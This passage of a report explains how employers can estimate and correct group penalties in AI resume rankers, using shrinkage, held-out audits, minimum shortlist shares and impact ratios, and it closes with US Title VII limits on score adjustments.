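Correcting only after a significant result can also produce corrections that are far off. If the true penalty is 0.5 points and the standard error is 1.5, an estimate has to be at least 2.9 points from zero to be significant. About 6% of audits would reach that level by chance, and each would lead to a correction at least 2.4 points off. About one in six of those corrections would be in the wrong direction.

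Some estimates are precise enough to make the decision easy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* estimated women's advantage at 0.139 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.106 to 0.173. The standard error is therefore about 0.017, an eighth of the effect. However, the estimate averages several models, and the interval does not show how far any one model is from that average.

A small standard error $s$ doesn't help if the audit measures the wrong thing. If the estimate is off by $b$ points on average, the expected squared error after correcting is $s^2+b^2$, and more data reduces only the first term. Chen and Xiao made 41,717 paired comparisons, but the large disparity in their forced choices came mainly from the order and format of the resumes, so an employer who corrected for it would have created a bias.

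The employer can also add only part of the estimate. The fraction that minimises the expected squared error is $\delta^2/(\delta^2+s^2)$. In the first example this is 10%, which lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.225. Calculating this fraction requires the true penalty, but audits of other jobs can show roughly how large penalties tend to be.

### One correction for all jobs or one for each

Suppose an employer audits many jobs. The true penalties average $\mu=1.0$ point and vary between jobs with a standard deviation of $\tau=1.0$. Each job's own estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The table compares four policies, treating $\mu$ and $\tau$ as known.

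| Policy | Expected squared error per job | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $\mu^2+\tau^2$ | 2.00 |
| Separate correction for each job | $s^2$ | 2.25 |
| One pooled correction | $\tau^2$ | 1.00 |
| Partial pooling | $\tau^2s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ | 0.69 |

Separate corrections do worse here than no correction because each is estimated from a small audit and is therefore noisy. The pooled correction has little noise but ignores real differences between jobs. It does better than separate corrections whenever penalties vary less between jobs than the per-job estimates vary by chance.

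*Partial pooling*, also called shrinkage, moves each job's estimate toward the average penalty:

$$\tilde\delta_j=w_j\,\hat\delta_j+(1-w_j)\,\mu,\qquad w_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}$$

Here $\hat\delta_j$ is the estimate for job $j$ and $s_j$ is its standard error. If a job's estimate is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, its weight is $1/(1+2.25)$, or 0.31. The correction is then 0.31 × 2.0 + 0.69 × 1.0, or about 1.3 points. If a larger audit reduced the standard error to 0.5, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the correction to 1.8 points.

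In practice, the employer has to estimate the average and the between-job variation from the same audits. The variance of the job estimates includes both real differences and noise, so the employer can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from that variance. If the result is negative, there is no evidence that the penalty differs between jobs, and it makes sense to use a single pooled correction. With 20 jobs, estimating the average raises the last two errors in the table to about 1.06 and 0.77. Uncertainty about $\tau$ adds a little more to the last one.

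Pooling has another benefit for employers who estimate bias by matching the two groups' score distributions, as Vardasbi and colleagues do. Matching the distributions separately for each search would push the groups toward equal results every time, even where one group's resumes really were better. Pooling many searches leaves room for such differences.

### Grading employers from noisy audits

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used a more elaborate form of shrinkage to compare large companies. The three economists sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 firms, applying for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. They usually sent four pairs of applications for each job, with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name in each pair. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.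 The gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms, after allowing for sampling error.

The researchers estimated the whole distribution of gaps across firms, then combined it with each firm's own result. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. The table shows three of the 23. The third column shows the results of the simple shrinkage formula, using an average gap of 2.1 and a between-firm standard deviation of 1.9. All figures are in percentage points.

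| Measured gap | Standard error | Simple formula | Kline and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.52 | 1.97 | 5.68 | 8.35 |
| 7.87 | 2.49 | 4.22 | 4.98 |
| 2.78 | 1.40 | 2.54 | 1.83 |

The simple formula works best when the true gaps are normally distributed. In this experiment, most firms had small gaps and a few had very large ones. That probably explains why the researchers' method left the most extreme firm close to its measured gap and moved the third firm below the overall average. A resume ranker could similarly have almost no penalty for most jobs and a large one for a few. The simple formula would then undercorrect those few.

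In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), the same researchers named the firms and graded 97 of them. They left out firms with very few contacts or jobs. They also switched to proportional gaps, because a firm that contacts few applicants cannot have a large gap in percentage points. The average measured gap was about 10% in favour of White names, and the average standard error was slightly larger. The estimates for 21 firms favoured Black names, but according to a statistical test, chance could easily explain all 21.

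Shrinkage changed the order of the worst firms. AutoNation had the largest measured gap and Genuine Parts only the sixth largest, but AutoNation's estimate was noisier. After shrinkage, Genuine Parts ranked as the most biased and AutoNation came second.

To turn the estimates into grades, Kline and colleagues considered every pair of firms. Ranking a pair correctly earns $\lambda$ points, ranking it the wrong way round loses 1 point, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If $\pi$ is the probability that the first firm is the more biased, ranking it as worse is worthwhile when $\lambda\pi>1-\pi$, that is, when

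$$\pi>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which requires a probability of at least 80%. Judging each pair of firms separately can produce contradictions. For example, firm 1 may tie with firm 2, and firm 2 with firm 3, even though firm 1 is clearly worse than firm 3. They therefore chose all the grades together to get the best total.

The 97 firms fell into three grades. Two received the worst grade, with an estimated average gap of 24%, and 14 received the best, with an estimated average gap of 3%. The other 81 were in between. The researchers expected this grading to put 3.9% of all pairs of firms in the wrong order. Giving every firm its own rank would have raised that to 27%.

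Industry explained more than half of the variation in firms' gaps, so the researchers also shrank each firm's estimated gap toward the average for its industry. The resulting four grades explained 70% of the variation between firms, up from 25% without industry information, but the expected share of misordered pairs rose to 5.6%. An employer with many jobs could likewise shrink each job's estimated penalty toward the average for similar jobs.

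Shrinkage can also make a ranking worse. Firms with noisier estimates tended to have larger gaps, but standard linear formulas shrink the noisiest estimates the most. In this dataset, ranking firms by these shrunken estimates was less reliable than ranking them by the unadjusted ones. Employers should check whether the jobs with the noisiest audits also tend to have the largest penalties.

### Measuring the penalty after a correction

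A correction always removes the average gap in the audit used to estimate it, even if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the true penalty is 0.5 points, but a small audit estimates it at 2. Adding 2 points to every B version makes the average difference in that audit zero, but on new resumes it would put B ahead by 1.5 points on average. Separate corrections for each job make the audit result even more misleading, because every job's gap is then zero on the original resumes.

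The remedy is a *held-out audit*, which uses resumes that the employer did not use to set the correction. All versions of a resume have to stay in the same audit, or the second audit will contain material that the employer has already used. The held-out audit also needs to be large. If both audits have a standard error of 1.5 points, the gap remaining in the second will have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, even if the method has no systematic error. A result near zero would then be weak evidence that the correction is right.

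Corrected scores can also hide the penalty. If the system takes 2 points from B and the employer adds 2, an audit of the final scores finds no difference. Suppose a vendor's update then raises the penalty to 3 points. The same audit finds a 1-point gap, and someone who has forgotten the existing correction might set it to 1 point instead of raising it to 3. Employers should store the raw score, the correction and the model version for every application, and audit the raw scores as well as the final ones. Subtracting the correction later may not recover the raw scores if the software has capped or rounded the corrected ones.

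If a vendor trains a new model on past shortlists based on corrected scores, those shortlists reflect both the old penalty and the employer's correction. The new model may have a smaller penalty as a result, which would make the old correction too large.

The shrinkage formula also shows why each new model needs its own audit. The race gaps that Gao and colleagues measured for three successive OpenAI models vary about ten times as much as the error in each measurement. If we treat model versions like jobs in the formula, an audit of a new version that is as large as the earlier audits would get about 99% of the weight, and the average of the earlier versions about 1%.

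Moving to another model in the same family is also a reason to re-audit. Llama-3.1-8B clearly favoured Black names, but the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant gap. Changing the prompt can also change the result, as in the salary tests by Keita and colleagues.

Using some of the same resumes in every audit makes it easier to see what an update changed. The employer should also add new ones, because repeated adjustments based on the same resumes will gradually fit the quirks of that set.

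### Minimum shares of the shortlist

Employers who cannot estimate the penalty well can instead reserve part of the shortlist for each group. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. It required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies a version that reserves several places.

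These rules need group labels but no estimate of the penalty. If the system takes the same number of points, or the same percentage, from everyone in B, B's applicants stay in the same order. The same person therefore gets a reserved place whether the penalty is 1 point or 10.

The 2020 study also considers whether repeated use could reduce a hiring panel's bias, as the panel sees how well the people it chose perform. A resume ranker would not learn from this unless someone retrained it on the results.

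### A reserved place when bias is proportional

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when a reserved place improves the quality of the finalists. In their model, $n$ people from a majority group and $\alpha n$ from a minority group apply. Everyone's potential comes from the same power law:

$$\Pr(\text{potential}\ge t)=t^{-a},\qquad t\ge1,\ a>1$$

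Under a power law, a few people have far more potential than the rest, as with researchers' citation counts. The smaller $a$ is, the more extreme those few are. A committee judges the majority correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor $\beta$, then picks the top $k$ as finalists. If no finalist is from the minority, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked finalist with the highest-ranked minority applicant.

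The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every minority applicant last. Let there be two finalists, and let $z$ be the expected potential of the best majority applicant. For a large pool, the second-best majority applicant has an expected potential of $(1-1/a)z$, and the best minority applicant has $\alpha^{1/a}z$. The rule raises the finalists' expected total potential if the second figure is larger, that is, if

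$$\alpha>\left(1-\frac1a\right)^a$$

With $a=2$, the rule helps if there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. As $a$ increases, this minimum ratio rises toward 0.37. When $a$ is close to 1, the rule can help even if minority applicants are rare, because the best applicant in a small group may well be better than the second-best in a large one.

With a smaller bias, the committee's ranking contains some information. The rule only takes effect when every finalist beat the best minority applicant, possibly because the finalists were better. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any given $\alpha$ and $a$, reserving one of two finalist places raises expected quality only if $\beta$ is above a threshold. In some cases no bias is large enough. For groups of equal size, the threshold is about 1.85 when $a=2$ and 1.27 when $a=5$, so the committee would have to undervalue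 minority applicants by about 46% or 21%, respectively, before the rule helped.

They also give the probability that the new finalist is better than the one replaced, when the rule changes the list:

$$1-\left(\frac{1+\alpha\beta^{-a}}{1+\alpha}\right)^k$$

With equal groups, two finalists and $a=2$, 75% of the changes the rule makes bring in a stronger finalist if the committee ranks minority applicants last, and 61% do if the committee halves its estimate of their potential. If the bias is only 3%, the rule still changes about a quarter of the lists, but only about 6% of those changes bring in a stronger finalist, and the rest bring in a weaker one. In this model, a reserved place is therefore a poor remedy for a bias of a few percent. The rule does better with more finalists, since Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if it helps with $k$ finalists, it also helps with $k+1$.

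The result is different if potential has a maximum. With two finalists and groups of equal size, the rule then helps in any sufficiently large pool, provided the bias keeps every minority applicant's rating clearly below the maximum. The top two majority applicants will almost always be so close to the maximum that even a small bias ranks them above the whole minority group. The rule replaces the second of them with the best minority applicant, which helps because the best of one group is on average better than the second-best of an equal group. The gain can be tiny, though. With 1,000 people in each group and potential spread evenly from 0 to 100, the replacement adds about 0.1 points on average.

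The model can also estimate bias from past hires. With equal groups and one hire a year, the expected minority share of hires is $1/(1+\beta^a)$. If minority applicants received 20% of the jobs and $a$ is 2, the estimated bias factor is 2. If a correction had already raised their share to 50%, the same calculation would give a factor of 1, indicating no bias, even though the committee's judgment had not changed.

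### Equal selection rates when noise is unequal

A minimum share can improve the quality of the applicants selected even when there is no penalty. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) assume that both groups have the same normal distribution of true quality, and that scores are correct on average but noisier for group A. Ranking everyone by score then selects too many applicants from group A if fewer than half of all applicants are selected.

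Let $\sigma_W$ be the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_G$ that of the noise in group $G$. The expected quality of someone with score $x$ is

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_G^2}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is now the average quality. The noisier the score, the closer this estimate is to the average. Someone from A with a high score is therefore probably less good than someone from B with the same score.

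Emelianov and colleagues compare ranking by score with rules that require each group's selection rate to be at least a set fraction of the other's. They prove that equal selection rates give higher average quality than ranking by score, except when exactly half of the applicants are selected, when the two are equal. A weaker requirement, such as four-fifths, gives average quality at least as high as ranking by score but no higher than equal rates.

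For example, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups, the noise in A's scores has a standard deviation of 6 points, and B's scores have no noise. The groups are the same size, and the employer selects 10% of all applicants.

| Rule | A selected | B selected | Average quality above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by score | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12.2 points |
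| Four-fifths minimum | 11.1% | 8.9% | 12.5 points |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 12.6 points |
| Rank by expected quality | 7.5% | 12.5% | 12.8 points |

Ranking by expected quality is the best of the four rules, but it requires knowing how noisy each group's scores are. Selecting at equal rates from each group gets most of the benefit without that information. It selects fewer people from A than ranking by score does, and the best rule selects fewer still, so equal rates always move the shortlist in the right direction.

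### When a minimum share lowers quality

The proof for equal rates covers a single round of selection, but most shortlists lead to interviews. Emelianov and colleagues also model a second round, in which the employer sees the true quality of everyone on the shortlist and picks the best. Equal shortlisting rates still help if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the final list or includes more than half of the applicants, but they can lower quality at lengths in between. In one simulation where the employer hired 10% of applicants, equal rates lowered quality when the shortlist included between about 20% and 50% of them. The loss never exceeded 2% in their simulations of this model, while gains at other lengths reached 40%. Equal rates on the shortlist could also make the final selection rates less equal than ranking by score would.

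Real differences in quality are a more common reason for a loss. Emelianov and colleagues treated scores from an Indian engineering entrance exam as true quality and added artificial noise. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and men's scores were also more spread out. Selecting men and women at equal rates lowered quality by around 2% when the noise was similar for both groups and few people were selected, but raised it by up to around 30% when women's scores were much noisier than men's.

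Requiring equal rates can also lower quality if the employer already allows for the noise. In the table above, it would reduce average quality from 12.8 to 12.6 points for an employer who ranks by expected quality.

The employer still has to choose the minimum, and the best choice depends on the unknown penalty. In the running example, with 1,000 applicants from each group and 146 places, B gets 46 places under the raw ranking and 59 after the 2-point flat correction. A minimum of 30% changes nothing, because B already has more than that. A minimum of 40% gives B at least 59 places, as the flat correction does. A minimum of 50% gives B 73, which has the same effect as adding 4 points, 2 too many. In this example, reserving half of the places lowers the quality of the shortlist about as much as ignoring the penalty does.

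## How a correction rule shows up in overall selection rates

An outside auditor of a hiring system often knows only how many people from each group applied and how many were shortlisted. Some correction rules fix the ratio between the groups' selection rates in advance, so these totals reflect the rule and not the scorer. Under other rules, the ratio depends on the cutoff, the job and the make-up of the applicant pool.

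### Impact ratios under each rule

In the running example, group A averages 70 points and group B averages 66, both with a spread of 10. The penalty accounts for 2 points of the 4-point gap. The table gives B's impact ratio under each rule when the groups are the same size.

| Rule | 50% of A selected | 10% of A selected | 1% of A selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
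| Flat correction of 2 points | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Minimum of 40% of places for B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Minimum of 50% of places for B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean matching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within-group norming | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flat correction leaves 2 points of the score gap, so the ratio of selection rates falls as the shortlist gets more selective. An employer could use the same ranker and the same correction for two jobs and pass the four-fifths rule in one but not the other, only because one shortlist had more places.

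Norming always gives a selection-rate ratio of 1 because it selects the same percentage of each group. A minimum share has the same effect if it matches B's share of the applicants, 50% here. Mean matching gives a ratio of 1 at every cutoff only because the two groups' scores have equal spreads. When B's spread was 8 points, mean matching gave a ratio of 0.55 with 10% of A selected.

At every cutoff where a 40% minimum for B changes the shortlist, B gets two places for every three that go to A, so the ratio is 0.67. When half of A passes, B already has 41% of the places without the rule, so the rule changes nothing.

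On a short list, a rule meant to equalise selection rates can only come close. If two groups of equal size compete for five places, the most even split is three to two. The ratio of their selection rates is then 0.67, which breaches the four-fifths rule only because places can't be divided.

### What a ratio of 1 leaves open

Suppose a ranker gave everyone in B a random score. Norming would still shortlist 10% of B, and the impact ratio would still be 1, even though the employer would be choosing those people at random. The ratio would also be 1 if the ranker took 20 points from everyone in B instead of 2. Once an employer uses norming or a proportional minimum share, a ratio of 1 is no evidence that the scorer is fair or accurate.

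A ratio of 1 can also occur without either rule. Each situation in the next table gives equal selection rates at every cutoff, assuming equal spreads and ignoring chance. A negative penalty means B is ahead.

| Situation | Gap in raw scores | Penalty in raw scores | Penalty in final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally qualified groups, no penalty, no correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally qualified groups, 2-point penalty, flat correction of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
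| B better qualified by 2 points, 2-point penalty, no correction | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B less qualified by 2 points, 2-point penalty, mean matching | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Equally qualified applicants from different groups get equal treatment only in the top two rows. In the third row, applicants from B end up 2 points behind equally qualified applicants from A, and in the last row they end up 2 points ahead.

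A ratio that falls as the cutoff rises is also ambiguous. The figures of 0.84, 0.69 and 0.58 in the first table would also result from an uncorrected 2-point penalty on B if the groups were equally qualified, or from an unbiased ranker with no correction if B's applicants were 2 points less qualified on average.

### Comparisons that separate the rules

An employer who has kept the raw scores can subtract them from the corrected ones. Under a flat correction, the difference is the same for everyone in B and in every pool. Under mean matching, the difference is the same for everyone in a pool but changes between pools. Under within-group standardisation, the difference varies with the raw score unless the groups have equal spreads.

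A minimum share changes who is selected without changing any scores. Its effect can be seen in the gap between the lowest raw scores selected from each group. With a flat correction of 2 points, the gap is about 2 points however many people the employer selects. With a 40% minimum share for group B, the gap is 1.8 points when 10% of group A passes and 2.5 points when 1% does.

An employer can use this comparison to identify the rule, but also needs a paired-resume audit to tell whether the rule is right. The audit supplies the two penalty columns in the table above.

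Selection totals from many pools can reveal norming, because it makes the ratio between groups' selection rates vary less than chance would. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for each job, the groups are equally qualified, the ranker has no penalty and about 10% pass. Chance alone would commonly put B's selection rate anywhere from 0.77 to 1.30 times A's, while norming within each pool would make the ratio 1.00 every time. A long run of ratios within a percent or two of 1 therefore points to norming or a proportional minimum share, not to an exceptionally fair ranker. This method doesn't work if the employer calculates the norms from earlier applicants, because chance differences between the old and new pools bring back the variation.

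Comparing selection rates across jobs also helps identify the correction rule. Norming scores by group within each job makes the groups' selection rates equal in every job. A flat correction leaves them unequal in any job where the penalty differs from the correction, and combining the jobs can hide these differences.

### Two jobs whose errors cancel

Suppose an employer uses the same ranker to fill two jobs. Groups A and B are equally qualified for both, the spread of scores is 10 points, and 1,000 people from each group apply for each job. The ranker scores group B 4 points too low for Job 1 and applies no penalty for Job 2. The employer audits the two jobs together, finds an average penalty of 2 points, and adds 2 points to every group B score. The cutoff passes 10% of group A.

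| | B's selection rate before correction | B's selection rate after correction | Impact ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 (4-point penalty) | 4.6% | 6.9% | 0.69, against B |
| Job 2 (no penalty) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 0.71, against A |
| Both jobs | 7.3% | 10.4% | 0.96, against A |

The correction improves the combined ratio from 0.73 to 0.96, but two jobs now breach the four-fifths rule instead of one, and they do so in opposite directions. In Job 1, 31 people from B still fail who would have passed without the remaining penalty, while in Job 2, 40 now pass who would not have passed on their qualifications. These errors largely cancel in the totals, which reflect only the net difference of 9 people.

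The errors don't cancel exactly because the normal curve rises toward the middle, so a 2-point advantage brings in more people than a 2-point disadvantage keeps out. B's combined rate would match A's if half of A passed, but if only 1% of A passed, B's rate would be 1.13%, giving A an impact ratio of 0.89.

The combined ratio also depends on where people apply, so it could change from year to year even if the ranker stays the same. Here it stays above 0.8 as long as about 21% to 85% of B's applicants choose Job 1. Setting a separate correction for each job, or using partial pooling if the audits are small, would move the corrections toward 4 points for one job and zero for the other.

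Combining jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither of them. Suppose one job accepts half of all applicants and another accepts 10%, with equal rates for both groups in each. If 80% of group A's applicants choose the easier job and 80% of group B's choose the harder one, the overall selection rates are 42% and 18%, a ratio of 0.43. This can happen even if the employer follows the rule and norms the scores within each job.

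Estimating a separate ratio for each job takes many applicants, however. In Job 1, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.69 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, even with 1,000 people in each group. With 100 people in each, it would run from about 0.27 to 1.75. Small employers may have to combine some jobs, ideally ones where they expect similar penalties.

### Four million applications to a single vendor

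*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* shows how much combining data from different jobs can hide in practice. It uses records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games instead of resumes. The games measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and planning ability.

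For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants were recommended.

White applicants had the highest selection rate in the combined data. The impact ratios were 0.90 for Black applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, so no group fell below the four-fifths threshold.

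The researchers then analysed the 1,746 positions one at a time, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
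|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction for multiple tests is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions. Without it, the tests would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants and 75 for adverse impact against Asian applicants.

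If every group in the flagged positions had been recommended at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The 11,513 are about 29% of the 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to those positions, so their recommendation rate there was on average about 29 percentage points below the highest group's. The gap between White and Black applicants in the combined data is only 5.8 points.

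Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the actual results, opposing gaps seem to cancel out less than that example suggests, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants. Most of the masking probably comes from averaging the worst positions with many others where the gaps were small, though smaller gaps in the opposite direction may have contributed.

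The summary also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact against them, but in the paper, 26% is the share of applications. The share of applicants is higher, at 30.7%, because some applied more than once.

Grouping positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 16.7% of the positions had adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, each based on ten positions or fewer.

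Across all positions, the position-level ratio averaged 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.96 for White applicants. Even the White average is below 1 because each ratio compares a group with the most successful group in that position, and that group varies, partly by chance. The averages therefore need careful interpretation. The counts of flagged positions are mostly unaffected because a position is flagged only if the difference is statistically significant.

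According to the paper, pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The constraint changes the model instead of adding points afterwards, so it is not a flat correction. It also cannot have worked like norming within each position's applicant pool, which would have produced ratios of 1. A model can give equal rates among the people used to develop it but unequal rates among later applicants. The researchers could not check whether this was the cause, because they had no access to the development process.

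Researchers from pymetrics had published selection rates for its models and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. They had combined all positions and employers, and combining them in the new study gives the same result. The data agreement gave the company 30 days to review a draft for confidential information and allowed it to have any remedial steps described in the publication. The paper describes none and quotes no reply from pymetrics. Another company had acquired pymetrics in August 2022.

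The study has no independent measure of applicants' qualifications, so it cannot separate a group penalty from other causes of the gaps. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and many positions had too few known members of a group to analyse. The researchers therefore expect their counts of affected people and positions to be too low.

### Opposite gender gaps in 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) tested how language models write and score resumes, and found gaps that cancel much more completely. Bocconi University, which publicised the results, described the average gap in screening scores as near zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

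The researchers had six models write 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random and kept the other instructions the same. The models then rated the applicants' suitability. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

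Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher than men by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. In a simulated screening round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass.

The effect on the impact ratio depends on how many people pass. Women's ratio would be about 0.90 if half of the men passed, but 0.52 if only 10% did.

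The gaps had two sources. One was a group penalty, meaning that changing only the stated gender on a resume could change its score. The other was that the models wrote different resumes for men and women, emphasizing friendliness and helping colleagues more in the women's. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

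Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, one of the experts in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed. This is plausible for some studies, since an audit of mostly male-dominated jobs would find a penalty for women and an audit of mostly female-dominated jobs would find an advantage. But it cannot explain conflicting results from audits that used the same jobs. He also recommends auditing each occupation separately, because a system that treats people unfairly in particular jobs would pass an audit based on averages.

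Overall selection rates in real applicant pools could hide the pattern just as well as the experiment's average does. For example, a male-dominated and a female-dominated occupation might be the same size, with 90% of the applicants in each belonging to the majority gender. If the majority passes at a rate of 50% and the minority at 45.2%, men and women both have an overall selection rate of 49.5%. Women who apply for mostly male jobs and men who apply for mostly female ones are at a disadvantage, and together they make up a tenth of all applicants.

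The results would fit a uniform correction applied to a bias that varies between occupations. If the original penalty in occupation $j$ is $\delta_j$ and the correction is $c$, the remaining gap is

$$r_j=\delta_j-c$$

The final scores alone do not determine the correction $c$. In the two-job example, penalties of 4 and 0 with a correction of 2 leave gaps of 2 and −2, as do penalties of 2 and −2 with no correction. A model could have learned from its training text that certain jobs are for men and others for women, and its average penalty could then be near zero without any developer having adjusted it.

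The researchers' experiments show that a uniform push is possible. According to Antipov, telling the models to favour women raised women's scores regardless of occupation. SMC España puts the overcorrection at more than 20%, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. Asking for gender neutrality changed little. Because these instructions were given in prompts, the results don't show that developers made a similar adjustment during training.

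Elass (2024) registered what appears to be the same project in May 2024 under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, with 45,000 planned resumes and gender differences in screening rates as a main outcome. The public part of the registration mentions various occupations but no comparison by women's share of the workforce, so it is unclear whether the researchers planned that comparison in advance. However, the similar gaps at the two ends of the scale make a chance finding less likely.

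To separate the two explanations, researchers would need scores from the same model before and after the training stage in which developers adjust its behaviour. A uniform correction would move the gap by roughly the same amount in every occupation, including those where women already had an advantage. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found between model generations could reflect such a shift, but they compared different models and did not break their results down by women's share of each occupation.

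## What the law allows employers to measure and to adjust

In the United States, an employer can be liable for selecting one group less often than another, but it may not change test scores according to race or sex to equalize the results. With the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote both rules into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination.

### Liability for unequal selection rates

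Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies equally to everyone but selects one group less often, without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a diploma and passing test scores for some jobs. According to Justia's summary of the decision, the appeals court had allowed these requirements because nobody had shown a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that requirements that led to one group being selected less often were unlawful unless they were related to the job.

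The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) sets out how a disparate-impact case works. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can also win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative.

In the running example, an applicant could start a case with B's impact ratio of 0.46, without knowing how much of the gap comes from a penalty. The employer would then have to defend the ranker as a measure of suitability for the job. A paired-resume audit that found a 2-point penalty would weaken that defence, because a name doesn't indicate how well someone can do the work. An employer who kept using the ranker after such an audit would also find it harder to call the discrimination unintentional.

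An employer can be liable for a discriminatory step in its selection process even if its overall figures are good. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the White ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this final result was no defence against a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test. An employer therefore can't rely on later hiring decisions to make up for a biased shortlist.

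### The 1991 ban

The ban applies to employment-related tests. An employer may not change applicants' scores, hold them to different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The table shows how this wording applies to the methods in earlier sections, assuming that a resume score counts as a test.

| Method | Does the applicant's group determine the change? | Likely position under the ban |
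|---|---|---|
| Flat correction | Yes | Unlawful, as an adjusted score |
| Mean matching or within-group norming | Yes | Unlawful, as an adjusted score |
| Separate cutoffs | Yes | Unlawful, because the ban names them |
| Minimum share of places | Yes, though scores stay the same | Probably unlawful, as separate cutoffs in effect |
| Redaction or counterfactual averaging | No | Probably lawful |

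The ban most clearly covers within-group norming, since Congress passed it in response to the normed aptitude test. A flat correction has a different purpose, but the ban has no exception for undoing a test's own bias. An employer could argue that the system had already altered the score by race, and that adding 2 points restores the proper result. This argument is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but to accept it, a court would have to read an exception into a short and plain rule. The argument is also weaker when the penalty varies, because some members of the group then receive points they never lost.

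A minimum share does not change the scores but can still create separate cutoffs. If half of 146 places are reserved for group B, the lowest successful score is about 84.5 in group A and 80.5 in group B. Even if the ban didn't apply, choosing someone because of race would still be disparate treatment under Title VII's general rules. Title VII also does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance.

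The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary preferences. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county agency promoted a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Her sex was one factor under a plan to bring more women into jobs they had rarely held, and the Court upheld the promotion. The ruling predates the 1991 ban on group-based score adjustments, so it is weak support for adding points to test scores today.

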